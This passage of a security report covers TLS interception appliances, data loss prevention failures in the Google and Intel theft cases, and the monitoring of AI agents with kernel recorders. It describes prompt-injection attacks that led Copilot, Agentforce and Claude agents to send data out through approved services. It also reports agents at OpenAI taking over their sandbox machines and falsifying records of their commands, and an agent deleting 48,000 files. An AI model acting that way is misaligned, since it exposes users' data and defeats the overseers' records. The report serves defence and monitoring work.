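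The paper's introduction gives higher figures than its results table for the share of intercepted connections that became less secure: 97% for Firefox, 32% for the shopping sites and 54% for Cloudflare. It does not explain the difference. The table is more reliable because its figures can be reproduced from the grade changes. Every Firefox version in the study started with an A, and 34.3% of the intercepted Firefox connections kept it, so the other 65.7% became less secure. *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, a summary by Bursztein, one of the paper's authors, also contains a wrong figure. It gives 62.3% for the shopping sites as a whole, but that is the figure for company middleboxes alone.

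The middlebox row is the most relevant to an organisation choosing a gateway. The researchers identified these connections by headers that proxies add to requests, and nearly two thirds of the connections offered export ciphers. The Firefox row is less relevant to companies, because almost half of the intercepted clients there matched a software library on Android phones, mostly on mobile networks. However, the researchers also looked at 25 large networks with high interception of Firefox, mainly financial firms, government agencies and educational institutions, and found that interception had worsened security at 24 of them.

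The method probably exaggerates the harm in one respect, because the sample contains too few careful proxies. A proxy that copies the client's handshake, as Blue Coat's did, is hard to detect from the handshake alone. But the grades leave out some harm. Browsers have extra protections, such as their own lists of revoked certificates, that none of the tested products had. The researchers also could count a faulty certificate check only if they recognised the product.

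### When interception improved security

Interception made 4.1% of the intercepted shopping-site connections and 14.0% of the Cloudflare ones more secure. A proxy with modern ciphers can protect an old browser that lacks them.

Much of the gap between the two figures comes from a change in what counted as secure. Browser makers still considered RC4 safe when the shopping sites collected their data in 2015. By May 2016 they had dropped it, and the researchers gave a C to any connection that offered it. An old browser with RC4 therefore started with a lower grade in the Cloudflare data, so a proxy had more room to raise that grade. Bursztein says the improvements are mostly an artefact of how the study ranked weak ciphers.

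The same change probably explains many of the 29.7% that fell from A to C, because a proxy that still offered RC4 in 2016 got a C even if the server chose a better cipher.

An organisation with old software that it can't update may still benefit from a well-configured proxy. A coding agent rarely has this problem, because its software is new and usually gets frequent updates.

### Certificate tests on 13 appliances

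Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018) examined company gateways more closely in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*. Between July 2017 and March 2018 they tested 13 appliances, in 17 versions, with default settings. They placed each appliance between a client and a web server that they controlled, and the server presented faulty certificates in 32 tests. Firefox refused all of these certificates when connected directly, so an appliance failed a test if it let the connection through.

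In the worst outcome, the appliance accepted a faulty certificate and gave the client a valid one of its own, so even a client that checked certificates carefully could not detect the fault.

| Flaw | Appliances | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate checks by default | 4 of 13 | An attacker on the path can pose as any website with a home-made certificate |
| The same signing key in every installation | 3 | Anyone who obtains a copy of the product can forge certificates that its customers' machines accept |
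| Certificates with MD5 signatures accepted | 11 | An attacker may be able to forge the approval of a trusted authority |
| Outside certificates accepted if the appliance's own key signed them | 4 | A thief with that key can deceive the appliance as well as the endpoints |
| Signing key file readable by any account on the appliance | 7 | A limited break-in can become the power to impersonate any site |
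| No check for revoked certificates | 10 | A stolen certificate keeps working after the authority cancels it |

WebTitan, UserGate, Comodo and Endian were the four that checked nothing by default. Comodo had a setting to turn checks on, but it still accepted the faulty certificates even with checks on. UserGate began inspecting traffic as soon as someone installed it, so its customers were exposed without having chosen interception.

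This flaw is more serious for agents than for most programs. An attacker who poses as the model provider receives the agent's prompts and API key. The attacker can also send replies containing tool calls, and the harness would treat each call as if it came from the model.

Trend Micro, McAfee and CacheGuard each shipped the same signing key to all their customers. CacheGuard's documentation wrongly stated that the installer generated a new one. McAfee recommended replacing the key, but only in a note inside the certificate, and its installer gave no warning. Trend Micro encrypted its key, but the researchers recovered the passphrase with a list of common English words. An organisation can avoid this flaw by generating its own key before it installs the root certificate on any endpoint.

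MD5 is a hash function, which reduces a certificate to a short code that the authority then signs. Attackers can construct two certificates with the same MD5 code, one harmless and one that lets its holder sign for any site. If an authority signs the harmless one, its signature is also valid for the other. The attack requires an authority that still signs with MD5, so it is much harder than getting a forged certificate past an appliance that checks nothing. One of the 11 appliances, Microsoft's, also passed the weak algorithm on to the client, so a browser could refuse it.

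Untangle's gateway checked certificates, but its list of trusted roots included a test certificate with a 512-bit key. According to Waked and colleagues, an attacker could work out the matching private key in under four hours.

Many appliances also hid weaknesses from the client. Ten presented TLS 1.2 to the client even when they had used an older version to reach the server. Four accepted a server certificate with a 512-bit key and issued a replacement with a 2,048-bit key. A log on the endpoint would record only the stronger connection between the client and the appliance, so an auditor has to check the appliance's connection to the server separately.

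### Antivirus products and Superfish

Some antivirus programs intercept connections on the user's own computer. In 2015 the journalist Hanno Böck examined three popular antivirus suites and found that all lowered security, according to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*. Durumeric and colleagues tested 20 products for home and office computers and found that 18 lowered security and ten of these had severe flaws. O'Neill and colleagues describe a parental filter that masked forged certificates, so a user would have had no warning of an attack.

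The best-known case is Superfish, an advertising program that came installed on some Lenovo computers. It added a root certificate so that it could insert advertisements into encrypted pages. The private key for that certificate became public in 2015, so anyone could create certificates that the affected computers would accept. The component that Superfish used for interception also failed to check websites' certificates.

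Similar mistakes continued after 2015. In November 2018 a model of Sennheiser wireless headphones required users to install a root certificate with insecure settings, which could have let an attacker impersonate websites to those users.

Durumeric and colleagues urged antivirus companies to reconsider whether to intercept traffic at all, since their software can already access local files and the browser's memory. The argument applies at least as well to agents, because the harness holds every prompt and reply in plaintext. Software on the endpoint can record them without handing the certificate check to a second party.

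### The US government's warning

In March 2017 US-CERT, the American government's computer emergency team, issued the alert *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, now on CISA's site. Citing the study by Durumeric and colleagues, US-CERT said that many interception products fail to verify the server's certificate chain before they forward a client's data. It added that the products seldom pass verification errors on to the client, which therefore treats the connection as sound.

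The alert advises organisations to weigh the advantages and disadvantages of interception before using it, but does not tell them to stop. The NSA gave similar advice two years later.

### How vendors responded

Durumeric and colleagues reported their findings to manufacturers in August 2016. Fortinet fixed its device the next month, and A10 had already added a setup wizard that recommended better ciphers. But many companies never replied. Several said that secure settings were the customer's responsibility and that they would not change their defaults. One refused to accept a vulnerability report without a product serial number.

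Waked and colleagues had little more success when they contacted six companies after their first tests in 2017. Three replied, one of them only with an automatic message. Netgate, which makes the pfSense gateway, said it opposed TLS interception in principle but offered it because customers asked for it.

Some products improved between 2016 and 2018. Microsoft's gateway began checking certificates, Cisco and Sophos dropped RC4, and Cisco also dropped export ciphers. But some upgrades introduced weaknesses, which is a reason to test a gateway again after upgrading it. A newer Cisco version accepted expired intermediate certificates that the previous one had blocked, and WebTitan fixed one known weakness but began accepting SSL 3.0, an obsolete predecessor of TLS.

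In more recent cases, vendors repaired the flaws faster. In December 2023 ESET disclosed that its traffic scanner had trusted intermediate certificates signed with MD5 or SHA-1, another outdated hash function. It distributed a fix automatically and knew of no attacks. In October 2024 Bitdefender (2024) reported a similar flaw, involving MD5, in the HTTPS scanner of Total Security, its antivirus suite. It rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and provided an automatic update. On the same day it disclosed that the scanner did not check whether certain certificates belonged to the site presenting them. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-6056* (2024), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a further flaw in the same scanner, which trusted some self-signed certificates.

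Gateways have often lacked automatic updates. Bursztein notes that interception software did not update itself as browsers do, so fixes were less likely to reach users. NSS Labs' *Cyber Assessment Firm Identifies Evasion Vulnerabilities in Enterprise Firewall Products* reports that the firewall makers Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet confirmed patches within days of its 2025 test results. Those results mainly concerned attacks that evaded the firewalls, so the patches are evidence of a quicker response but not of better certificate checks.

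### What newer tests cover

In *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (2024), Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone defined 49 certificate tests and ran them in 2022 on two proxies, Squid and Mitmproxy, and two antivirus products, from Kaspersky and ESET. Both proxies performed the checks that four of the appliances had skipped in 2018, refusing certificates that were self-signed, came from an unknown authority, named the wrong site or were not yet valid.

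The Squid result is encouraging for company gateways too, because most of the appliances that Waked and colleagues tested were built on Squid. But vendors choose how to configure Squid, and in 2018 Endian's gateway accepted every certificate because the option to do so was on by default.

Kaspersky's product often showed a warning and let the connection continue. An agent's package installer probably can't act on a warning, so an organisation should prefer a product that refuses the connection.

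The four products still handled revocation checks poorly. All of them allowed connections when they could not obtain revocation data. When the server itself sent a signed statement that its certificate was revoked, only ESET's product blocked the connection, and it did so only with some server software.

*On the Validation of Web X.509 Certificates by TLS interception products* (Wazan and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in earlier tests of proxies and antivirus tools, run between 2017 and 2019. Hwang's university seminar slides on that work (2025), which share its title, list five products that checked revocation in some form. All five had at least one method that accepted a certificate when the revocation data was unavailable. Browsers often do the same, so this is a weaker criticism of interception than a missing certificate check.

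Key usage is the field that states what a certificate may be used for. None of the three products tested on it passed, and one of the Bitdefender flaws disclosed in 2024 involved the same field.

A product that does well in a test suite may still have faults that the suite does not check for. The 49 tests run by Berbecaru and colleagues did not include certificates signed with MD5 or SHA-1, so they could not have detected the flaw that ESET disclosed a year later.

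They also tested no commercial network appliances. A buyer therefore can't use the grades from 2016 and 2018 to judge whether a current gateway from Cisco, Fortinet or Sophos is safe. Later papers don't always add new evidence. *Passive, Transparent, and Selective TLS Decryption for Network Security Monitoring* (2021) reports an overwhelming consensus that interception weakens connections, but its description of the middlebox tests closely follows the findings from 2017.

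Changes in TLS have reduced part of the problem. Both large studies of middleboxes finished before the IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018. That version dropped RC4 and the export ciphers, so a gateway that uses it on the outer connection avoids most of the cipher faults in the 2016 grades. The newer version does not help if the gateway accepts invalid certificates. *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026), an analysis of outbound TLS connections, found that insecure or outdated options were rare but had not disappeared.

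### Testing a gateway before agents use it

An organisation can run the most important checks itself, using badssl.com, a public site with deliberately faulty certificates and settings.

1. **Compare a direct connection with an inspected one.** If a client with direct internet access refuses one of the site's certificate tests, CISA says that the same client should also refuse it behind the gateway.
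2. **Make sure the gateway inspects the test site.** CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, found that Untangle's inspector left badssl.com alone by default. A tester who missed this would have been testing the browser. The certificate that reaches the client should come from the organisation's own root. Some tests also use unusual port numbers, and Waked and colleagues had to add nine of them before the appliances would intercept everything.
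3. **Use the agent's own tools as well as a browser.** Clients differ in what they catch. When Comodo's gateway passed along a trace of a self-signed certificate, Firefox blocked the connection and Chrome accepted it. A package installer or an agent harness may behave differently again.
4. **Check where the signing key came from.** Waked and colleagues installed each product twice and compared the keys. If two installations have the same key, the organisation should replace it before using the gateway.
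5. **Repeat the tests after every upgrade or change of settings.**

These tests cover certificates better than they cover the versions and ciphers the gateway uses day to day. *Thou Shall Not Pass* presents TLSGatekeeper, a tool that monitors handshakes on the network, compares the server's choices with the organisation's policy and reports violations without decrypting traffic. Such a tool, placed outside a gateway, could check the encryption the gateway negotiates. It would not show whether the gateway had checked the server's certificate, which TLS 1.3 encrypts.

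A buyer can also ask for certification under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its *PP-Module for SSL/TLS Inspection Proxy* includes requirements for certificate status checks, key storage and the connections on both sides of the proxy. Some requirements apply only if the vendor selects the matching feature, so the buyer should check which ones the evaluators tested.

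Retiring a gateway requires removing its root certificate from the endpoints. Berbecaru and colleagues point out that the certificate stays there after a product stops working, for instance because its licence has expired, and that such certificates can be valid for around ten years. Until someone removes the certificate, the endpoints will accept any website certificate signed with the old key. It also needs to be removed from agents' container images, because every container started from an old image will trust that key again.

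## Data loss prevention and how data has got past it

Once a gateway has decrypted traffic, many organisations use data loss prevention (DLP) software to judge the contents. DLP recognises data mostly by its form, such as a number with the right digits or a passage from a known document. It therefore works best on data that leaves unchanged, which has usually been sent by accident. In one well-documented case, a Google engineer uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files over almost a year, and the company found them only when it searched its logs months later.

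### How the software decides

The simplest DLP rules describe a pattern, such as 16 digits in a row. Many also check the number's checksum, a digit or short code calculated from the rest of the number and originally meant to catch typing errors. Pattern rules don't need a list of the organisation's data, so they can find a customer's card number that nobody has registered. They can't identify a product plan, because it has no fixed format.

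An administrator can register confidential documents in advance. The software computes a hash of each file and compares outgoing files with the stored hashes. A hash of the whole file matches only an identical copy, so many products also hash short, overlapping runs of words. A 1,000-word document contains 993 runs of eight words. If someone corrects one word in the middle, eight runs change and the other 985 still match. The software can recognise a pasted paragraph in the same way. The register needs constant upkeep, because agents write new documents all day and a new document has no stored hashes until somebody registers it.

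An author or an automatic rule can label a document as confidential, so that the DLP software checks the label instead of analysing the text. This is quick and causes few disputes about what counts as sensitive. But it depends on documents being labelled correctly, and text copied out of a labelled file doesn't necessarily keep the label.

Trained classifiers can recognise sensitive material that nobody has registered or labelled. Developers train a model on examples of, say, source code and ordinary correspondence, and the model then scores each new text. An administrator sets the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more sensitive files but also flags more harmless ones. A classifier's mistakes are often hard to explain, whereas an analyst can read a pattern rule and correct it.

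Most products combine these methods.

### A card-number rule in numbers

Card numbers are the standard example of a pattern with a checksum. Most have 16 digits, and the last is a check digit chosen to satisfy the Luhn algorithm, which works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If doubling gives a number above 9, subtract 9.
3. Add the results to the digits that were not doubled.
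4. Accept the number if the total is a multiple of ten.

An example is 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that payment companies use for testing. The doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which contribute 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s contribute 8. The total is 30, so the number passes.

The last digit is never doubled, so for any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of ten. A random 16-digit number therefore has a one in ten chance of passing. If a company's order numbers also have 16 digits and an employee sends out a list of 10,000 of them, the rule will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Numbering the orders in sequence doesn't help, because one number in each block of ten still passes.

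Suppose the same traffic contains 20 real card numbers. The rule finds all 20, but they make up 2% of its 1,020 alarms. At two minutes per alarm, an analyst needs 34 hours to check all 1,020.

An administrator can tighten the rule by checking the first digits as well. Visa numbers start with 4, and Mastercard numbers start with 51 to 55 or 2221 to 2720. Those ranges cover 20% of random 16-digit numbers, so the 1,000 false alarms fall to about 200. The actual reduction depends on how the company numbers its orders. If every order number starts with 4, the extra check removes no false alarms, and if every one starts with 2026, it removes them all. The rule could also require a word such as "card" or an expiry date nearby, but it would then miss card numbers that appear without either.

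Issuers can provide better checksums when they design a format to be easy to detect. GitHub's access tokens begin with fixed letters and contain a 32-bit checksum, which a random string would satisfy about once in 4.3 billion tries, so a rule for such tokens produces almost no false alarms. These credentials are a sensible place for an organisation with coding agents to start, because agents often read configuration files and a leaked token can do damage within minutes.

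Agents also multiply alarms. If an agent reads the list of 10,000 order numbers and its harness resends the conversation each round, the 1,000 false matches can appear in each of the next 50 requests. A DLP product that treats each request as new would report 50,000 matches for one file. If the product blocks a request because of one card number, the next request will fail too unless the harness removes the number from the conversation.

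### Where the software runs

Network DLP scans traffic at a proxy or gateway. It covers many machines at once, but someone has to decrypt the traffic first. For agents, a gateway for model calls is a natural place to do this.

DLP on the endpoint checks a file before the sending program encrypts it, and it can also control copies to external drives, which never cross the network. Its coverage depends on which programs and routes the product monitors. Rules written for browser uploads, email and USB drives may not apply to command-line tools, which a coding agent uses for most of its work, so a buyer should test the product with the agent itself.

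DLP in a cloud service scans files the service already holds, usually through an interface the service provides to customers. It has information that a network device lacks, including who owns a file and who can access it through sharing. However, an organisation can scan only its own accounts. If an employee or an agent uploads a file to a personal account at the same service, the organisation has no right to inspect it.

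### Why matching needs readable, unchanged data

Every method apart from labels compares text with something, so the software first has to extract the text. It may not be able to open an encrypted archive or an unusual file format, and it can read a picture of a page only if it includes text recognition. An organisation has to decide whether to block files the software can't read, which stops some legitimate work, or let them through, in which case the log should at least record that nobody checked the contents.

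The second condition is that the data keeps its form. A translated contract shares almost no words with the original, so document fingerprints no longer match. Turning a table of salaries into a chart keeps the information but removes the column of numbers that a rule would look for. Classifiers handle rewording better than fingerprints do, but only if they were trained on similar material.

Agents change the form of documents much more often than people do, because summarising, translating and reformatting are a large part of what users ask for. An agent that summarises a confidential report in a support ticket has disclosed the report's main points, probably without triggering a fingerprint rule, even though it wasn't trying to hide them. DLP designed to detect copied files is poorly suited to software that mostly produces new text.

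### The Google case

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software for the data centres that train large AI models, a job that gave him access to the documents he later took. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes the controls around him. Google had a data loss prevention (DLP) system that monitored and logged certain transfers to and from its network. It also logged employees' file transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox, and both automated tools and analysts regularly checked login and badge records.

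Between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023, Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files with confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account. He first changed the form of the material, which prosecutors said helped him avoid "immediate detection". Using an account on Google's own cloud service may also have helped.

Google did detect a later upload. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding sent more files to a second personal account. Six days later he told a Google investigator that he wanted them as evidence of his work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He did not mention the earlier files. On 29 December Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of his own start-up. It suspended his access, locked his laptop and searched his past network activity, where it found the uploads from 2022 and 2023, the first of them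 by then 19 months old.

The evidence had therefore been in Google's logs all along. The indictment doesn't make clear whether the DLP system scanned the uploads and found nothing suspicious, or never scanned them. Either way, Google had good reason to search the history on 8 December, when it knew that an employee had sent files to a personal account. The three-week delay mattered because, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* (2026), Ding downloaded the stolen material to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on 26 December, and so after the interview. An organisation that confirms one improper transfer should search everything else the same account has sent, including transfers that raised no alarm.

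Badge records were unreliable too. Google's systems could flag an employee whose login location didn't match where their badge was scanned. But a colleague scanned Ding's badge on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China. Investigators needed camera footage, a record from a separate system, to discover that the badge records were wrong.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) put the loss at more than 500 files, and prosecutors doubled that figure 11 months later. The trial concerned a smaller set, which Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* puts at 105 documents. Prosecutors described more than two thousand pages about Google's chips, its networking hardware and the software that runs thousands of chips as one system.

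A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese government, but left the theft convictions in place (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to one year minus a day in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

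The defence had disputed that the documents were trade secrets, which the law defines as requiring reasonable protection by their owner. The surviving convictions mean that Google's protection met that test. It is a weak test for judging a monitoring system, since a company can take reasonable measures and still miss a theft for 19 months. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* says that the August ruling does not "exonerate Google's security posture either". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge's ruling, which called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". If that is right, the theft got past Google's controls without much planning.

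### The Intel case

Intel's lawsuit against Jinfeng Luo, a former software engineer, alleges a much faster loss. The details below are Intel's allegations, taken from press reports on its court filing. Intel told Luo on 7 July 2025 that he would lose his job at the end of the month, and sued him on 31 October, according to Security Boulevard's *Intel Sues Ex-Employee It Claims Stole 18,000 Company Files* (2025).

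About a week before his last day, Luo tried to copy files from his work laptop to an external drive, but Intel's DLP software blocked the transfer (Harris, 2025, *Fired Intel Engineer Facing Lawsuit After Downloading 18,000 “Top Secret” Files*). Five days later he tried a different kind of storage device and succeeded. Over four days he transferred nearly 18,000 documents, some of them marked "top secret", according to ITPro's *Laid off Intel engineer accused of stealing 18,000 files*. Intel detected this transfer and opened an investigation. It tried for months to reach Luo and get the files back, and is now seeking $250,000.

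ITPro adds that the first attempt raised no red flags. This is compatible with Harris's account, because software can block a transfer without alerting anyone. If that happened, Intel had a warning five days before the loss and nobody acted on it. A blocked copy by an employee who has just received notice deserves a phone call, even though no data has left. Likewise, when DLP blocks an agent's upload, someone should review the session and not only count the block as a success, because the agent still has its task and may well look for another way to finish it.

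In an older collection of cases, researchers at CERT's insider-threat centre at Carnegie Mellon University found that many people who stole intellectual property did so within 30 days of leaving. They advised employers to review logs from around each departure. Such a review would fit the allegations against Luo, but it would have missed Ding's main uploads, which ended almost eight months before he resigned.

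Two court cases can't establish how often DLP fails. Companies rarely sue over a transfer they stopped, and unnoticed thefts never reach court.

### How data leaves organisations

The telecommunications company Verizon publishes the broadest yearly count of data breaches, based on cases from almost a hundred contributors. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, and its main dataset runs from November 2024 to October 2025. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if an unauthorised party received the data. The table gives the share of breaches in three of Verizon's categories.

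| Category | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| System intrusion (mostly multi-step attacks from outside) | 36% | 53% | 61% |
| Miscellaneous errors | 25% | 12% | 8% |
| Privilege misuse (people abusing access they legitimately have) | 8% | 7% | 3% |

In the latest edition, errors caused roughly 1,800 breaches and misuse about 700. The percentages could have fallen without staff becoming more careful or more honest, because a rise in outside attacks lowers the share of everything else. The mix of contributors also changes from year to year.

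The share of breaches attributed to insiders varies a lot between industries. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) attributes 22% of breaches in education and 19% in healthcare to insiders, but 12% in finance and 5% in manufacturing. These figures include mistakes as well as theft.

Verizon also analyses events that DLP software has flagged. Employees' use of unapproved AI services was the third most common non-malicious insider action in that data in 2025, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. Across 858,440 events, source code was the data type people most often submitted to outside AI models, followed by images and other structured data. Research and technical documentation appeared in 3.2% of policy violations.

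Wider use of AI helps explain the growth, as the share of employees who regularly use it on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year. So does the use of accounts that don't belong to the company, through which 67% of users reached AI services. Destination filters usually can't distinguish these accounts from the company's own.

These are counts of alarms, so they reflect what DLP is set up to notice more than everything that leaves. To judge accuracy, a buyer would need to know the share of sensitive transfers that the software flags and the share of its alarms that are correct. Neither Verizon's summary nor the Google indictments include these figures. Even honest figures from a vendor would be of limited use, because the error rate depends heavily on what an organisation's ordinary data looks like, as in the example of the order numbers.

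### Agents that sent data to approved services

In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) argues that agents resemble insiders because they can operate with legitimate credentials. The comparison is useful, but agents don't show some of the signs that eventually expose a human insider, such as resigning, booking a one-way flight or presenting a start-up to investors. An agent can also act against its user's interests without any motive of its own, because an outsider's instructions in a web page or an email can end up in its prompt. Security researchers have shown several times that this attack, called prompt injection, can send data out through an approved service.

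In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and files. An email from outside could cause Copilot to send internal information to the attacker without the user clicking on anything. The data left through a Microsoft service that Copilot's rules treated as safe. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its servers and said it had not affected any customers.

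Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for business agents. In September 2025 another security company, Noma Security, showed that text in an ordinary customer enquiry could make an Agentforce agent send customer records to an outside domain. Salesforce's rules still allowed the domain because it had once been legitimate, but its registration had expired and the researchers had bought it for a few dollars. Salesforce took back the domain and began restricting agents' output to a list of trusted addresses. That fix works only while somebody maintains the list, so each entry needs an owner and a review date.

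In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated that instructions hidden in a document could make Claude upload a user's data to somebody else's Anthropic account. Claude's environment for running code could reach only approved domains, but these included the one for Anthropic's own API, which all its customers share. Anthropic first rejected the report as outside the scope of its security programme, then said this had been a mistake. It had already mentioned the risk in its documentation and advised users to watch Claude's work and stop it if it used data unexpectedly, which gives little protection when an agent runs unattended. A filter that checked the account each upload belonged to, as well as the domain, would have addressed the cause.

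Researchers demonstrated all three flaws without stealing any real customer's data. The demonstrations show that the route exists, but not how often anyone has used it. Destination rules would not have stopped the data in any of them, because each destination was on the approved list. DLP that inspects contents might have helped if the data had kept a recognisable form, such as a list of customer records.

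Agents can also bypass labels because of a software fault. In early 2026 Microsoft 365 Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential, although customers had set DLP policies to prevent this. Microsoft attributed the problem to a coding error that affected drafts and sent messages, and began distributing a fix in February. The control failed, but the summaries went to people who could already open the emails, not to outsiders. A label protects a file only if every program that reads the file enforces it, and each agent an organisation adds is another such program.

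### The reply that DLP is for accidents

Many defenders of DLP accept most of this criticism but say the technology was never meant to stop a determined thief. Its main purpose is to catch mistakes, such as an employee attaching the wrong spreadsheet, where nobody has tried to disguise the data. On this view, the Google case is a poor test of DLP because the theft was deliberate.

Verizon's figures give the reply only limited support. Errors caused more than twice as many breaches as misuse, but the errors category also includes faults such as a database that an administrator has accidentally left open to the internet. Outsiders fetch that data themselves, so there is no outgoing email or upload for a DLP rule to check. The flagged uploads to AI services are better evidence, because they are mostly the kind of careless disclosure that DLP is meant to find, and the software found them.

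The reply is partly right for agents. In the published cases where agents deleted files, they were usually trying to do what the user had asked, so most of their leaks will probably be accidents too. An agent that reads a settings file and sends an access token to its model provider doesn't try to hide the token. A pattern rule at the gateway has a good chance of catching it, and organisations should have one. But an agent can also accidentally leak text it has just rewritten, which rarely happens when a person sends the wrong attachment. In those cases, the usual assumption that accidentally leaked data keeps its original form is wrong.

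Limiting what an agent can read is therefore safer than relying on recognising the data on its way out. If an agent that answers customers' questions has no access to the payroll folder, it can't summarise the payroll in a reply, and nobody has to write a rule to recognise the summary.

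## Recording the agent's actions on the machine

An organisation that limits what its agents can read also needs to check that the limits work. Endpoint monitoring can check this for every class of action in the inventory, including those that produce no network traffic. Its weakness is that the record comes from the machine the agent is using. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI took control of the machines running their sandboxes and falsified some records of their own commands.

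### What the kernel can record

A recorder in the kernel can log system calls from any program, so it doesn't depend on the agent's harness to report its own actions.

| Event | What the record usually contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Process start | The program, its arguments, the user account, the parent process and the time | Why the parent started it |
| File open | The path, the process, and whether it asked to read or write | What the process did with the contents |
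| Connection | The process, the destination address and the port | The contents, and often the site's name |
| Process exit | The time and a success or error code | Whether the result was what the user wanted |

Because each process has a parent, the recorder can build a tree of processes. If the harness opens a shell, the shell starts a package installer, and the installer starts a compiler, an analyst can trace the compiler back to the harness. If the developer runs the same compiler from a terminal, the chain leads to the terminal instead. A network log can't distinguish these two cases. Operating systems reuse process numbers, so the recorder also has to keep start times, or it may attach a process to the wrong parent.

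On Linux, many recorders use eBPF, a way to run small programs inside the kernel, which checks them first. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism.

1. A tool with high privileges loads an eBPF program into the kernel.
2. The kernel's verifier examines the program first. It rejects any program that it can't show to be safe, for example because the program might run forever or access memory it shouldn't.
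3. The tool attaches the program to a hook, which is a point in the kernel such as the start of a process or a particular system call.
4. Each time the kernel reaches the hook, the program runs and notes details such as the process and the file.
5. The program puts a record in a ring buffer, a queue that an ordinary program outside the kernel reads and stores.

The verifier protects the kernel from a faulty recorder, but it doesn't check whether the recorder covers the right events. Agent-Warden, Cui and colleagues' recorder, tracks six operations: creating a process, loading a program into it, ending the process, and reading, writing and renaming files. It doesn't track deletion. If an agent deleted 48,000 files, as Claude Code did in September 2026, Agent-Warden would record the process that ran but not which files it deleted. An organisation worried about lost files should check that its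 recorder logs deletions with their full paths.

### Linking events to the model's instructions

A kernel record can show that a shell deleted a folder, but not whether the model's output led to the deletion. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to make that connection by recording the model's traffic and the kernel's events on the same machine and matching them.

1. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the functions that programs call in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL. The probes copy each prompt before the library encrypts it and each reply after the library decrypts it.
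2. AgentSight reassembles replies that the service has streamed in pieces.
3. A second set of probes records process starts, file opens and connections.
4. A filter in the kernel keeps a tree of the agent's descendants and discards events from all other processes.
5. A program outside the kernel links each reply to the events it probably caused. It uses ancestry, timing and matching arguments.
6. AgentSight gives the linked events to a second language model with instructions to act as a security analyst. This model returns an explanation and a confidence score.

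In the earlier example of a reply with the command `rm -r build`, ancestry, timing and the command's argument together convincingly link the reply to the `rm` process. The process descends from the harness. It started soon after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds. The argument `build` appears in both the reply and the process record.

Each signal is much weaker alone. Ancestry covers everything the agent has started, including a server it launched an hour ago. Timing can match a process by coincidence, and arguments such as `build` or `test` recur all day. Some links will also lack one of the signals. If a user takes 30 seconds to approve a command, the process starts well outside the timing window, so the link depends on ancestry and arguments.

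AgentSight leaves the TLS connection intact, so it needs no root certificate and avoids the faulty certificate checks found in many interception products. But it needs a suitable probe for each encryption library. Before relying on such a tool, a buyer should run the agent and confirm that its prompts appear in the record.

### AgentSight's tests

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks on a Linux server, with three runs of each task with AgentSight and three without.

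| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure of less than 3% overhead is an average, and two of the three tasks exceeded it. The measurements are also rough, since the writing task took 1.1 seconds longer with AgentSight and a hosted model's response time can vary by more than that between runs. Three runs suggest that the overhead is small, but are too few to show which kind of task slows down most.

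The researchers also staged a prompt injection. They asked an agent to download and build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden command. The agent followed the command and sent a system file listing the machine's user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole sequence as 521 events and merged them into 37. The second model returned a high attack score for the trace, with the explanation that the agent's actions didn't fit its stated goal.

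A person can read 37 events in a few minutes, but in another test, six coding agents working together on a project left 3,153 events even after merging. AgentSight still revealed that agents kept waiting for files that others had locked. In a third test, it identified an agent stuck repeating a failed web search.

These cases show that linked records can explain an incident. They don't show how reliable the second model is, because one correct detection can't establish how often it flags harmless sessions, and Zheng and colleagues report no tests of this.

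### Following files and restricting actions

A process tree loses the trail when an agent writes a file and an unrelated program uses it later, as with the nightly job in the earlier coding session. Agent-Warden deals with this by marking the agent's process and letting the mark spread. A child process inherits it. A marked process passes it to any ordinary file it writes, and a file passes it to any process that reads it. When a child ends, its mark also goes to its parent. For each event, the rule is

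target's new mark = target's old mark OR source's mark

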